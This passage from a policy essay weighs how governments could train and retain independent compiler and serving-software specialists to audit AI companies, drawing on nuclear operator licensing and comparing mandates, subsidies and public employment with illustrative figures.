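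Suppose, again using invented figures, that training someone to repair GPU kernels costs $300,000, and that afterwards their work is worth $60,000 a year more than their pay. Over ten years the training produces $600,000, twice its cost. But if the specialist leaves after three years, the company has recovered only $180,000 and lost $120,000. The next employer gets the remaining $420,000 for nothing, or the specialist gets it as higher pay. If every company waits for another to do the training, nobody gets trained.

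Trainees could cover the cost themselves by accepting low pay while they learn, but few beginners can afford to give up $120,000. Large employers have more reason to train, because they can offer specialists interesting work for a whole career. That helps explain why cloud providers and AI companies still have experts. It also means the market tends to produce experts inside the companies that auditors have to examine.

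The nuclear rules weaken the incentive to wait. A licence covers a single plant and expires when the operator leaves the company, so a rival can't hire a licensed operator and put them straight to work. Every plant also has to train to the same standard, so none can undercut the others by skipping training. Where no law sets the hours, the industry has been readier to cut them. The NEI's *EB 16-05*, a bulletin from the nuclear industry's trade association, removed the industry's own minimum training hours for maintenance and technical staff and for unlicensed operators. Some of those hours may have been useless, but companies could drop the minimum without asking anyone's permission.

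Even a company that keeps its experts for life may train too few, because the public shares the benefits of their oversight. If a fault in an AI company's serving software misleads users, the company bears only part of the harm.

### Mandate, subsidy or public employment

A government that wants more lower-layer experts could require companies to train them, pay for the training, or employ the experts itself.

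A mandate works for reactors partly because Congress could specify exactly who it covers. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission training authorization* directs the NRC to set rules for simulator training, operating tests and requalification exams for plant operators. An AI company has no single equivalent of the operator, and a list of faults to practise would go out of date much faster. A narrower mandate might work better, such as one requiring the largest AI companies to show each year that some of their staff can diagnose planted faults in the serving software without using the company's own models.

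A mandate would help keep AI services working, but companies would still employ all the experts, so auditors would have no one independent to ask. A mandate would also need competent inspectors. In 1993 the NRC proposed to stop requiring every operator to pass an NRC-run exam, and plants now usually give the exams. The arrangement is credible because the NRC still has examiners who can judge the plants' exams, and it can still give its own. A government with no compiler specialists could not supervise an equivalent exam for compiler engineers.

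A subsidy deals most directly with the cost of training. In the example above, $120,000 would be enough to persuade the company to train someone it expected to lose after three years. But the new specialists would go wherever the pay was best, probably to the AI companies. The government could instead fund people to maintain open-source compilers and operating systems. They would get constant practice on real faults, and anyone could inspect their work. Or it could pay for training on condition that the specialist spends some years in public service or auditing.

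Public employment is the only one of the three that puts experts directly on the auditors' side. The EU's amended AI Act allows for this by letting the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. The office can also order companies to provide access and explanations. The cost need not be enormous. Thirty specialists at an assumed $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $12 million a year, of which $2 million would pay for spending one week in six on practice, as reactor operators do. Governments would struggle to match AI companies' pay, though, and audits alone might not provide enough faults to keep thirty people's skills up.

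For auditing, a small public team looks like the best of these options, provided its members spend part of their time on open-source work and planted faults. A mandate on the companies would also help, because it would give the team somewhere to observe live systems. Neither would help quickly. If lower-layer specialists need roughly the five to ten years of training that weapons designers do, a government that starts with beginners in 2027 would get its first fully trained auditors between 2032 and 2037. It could begin auditing sooner by hiring experienced engineers from the industry while there are still plenty of them.
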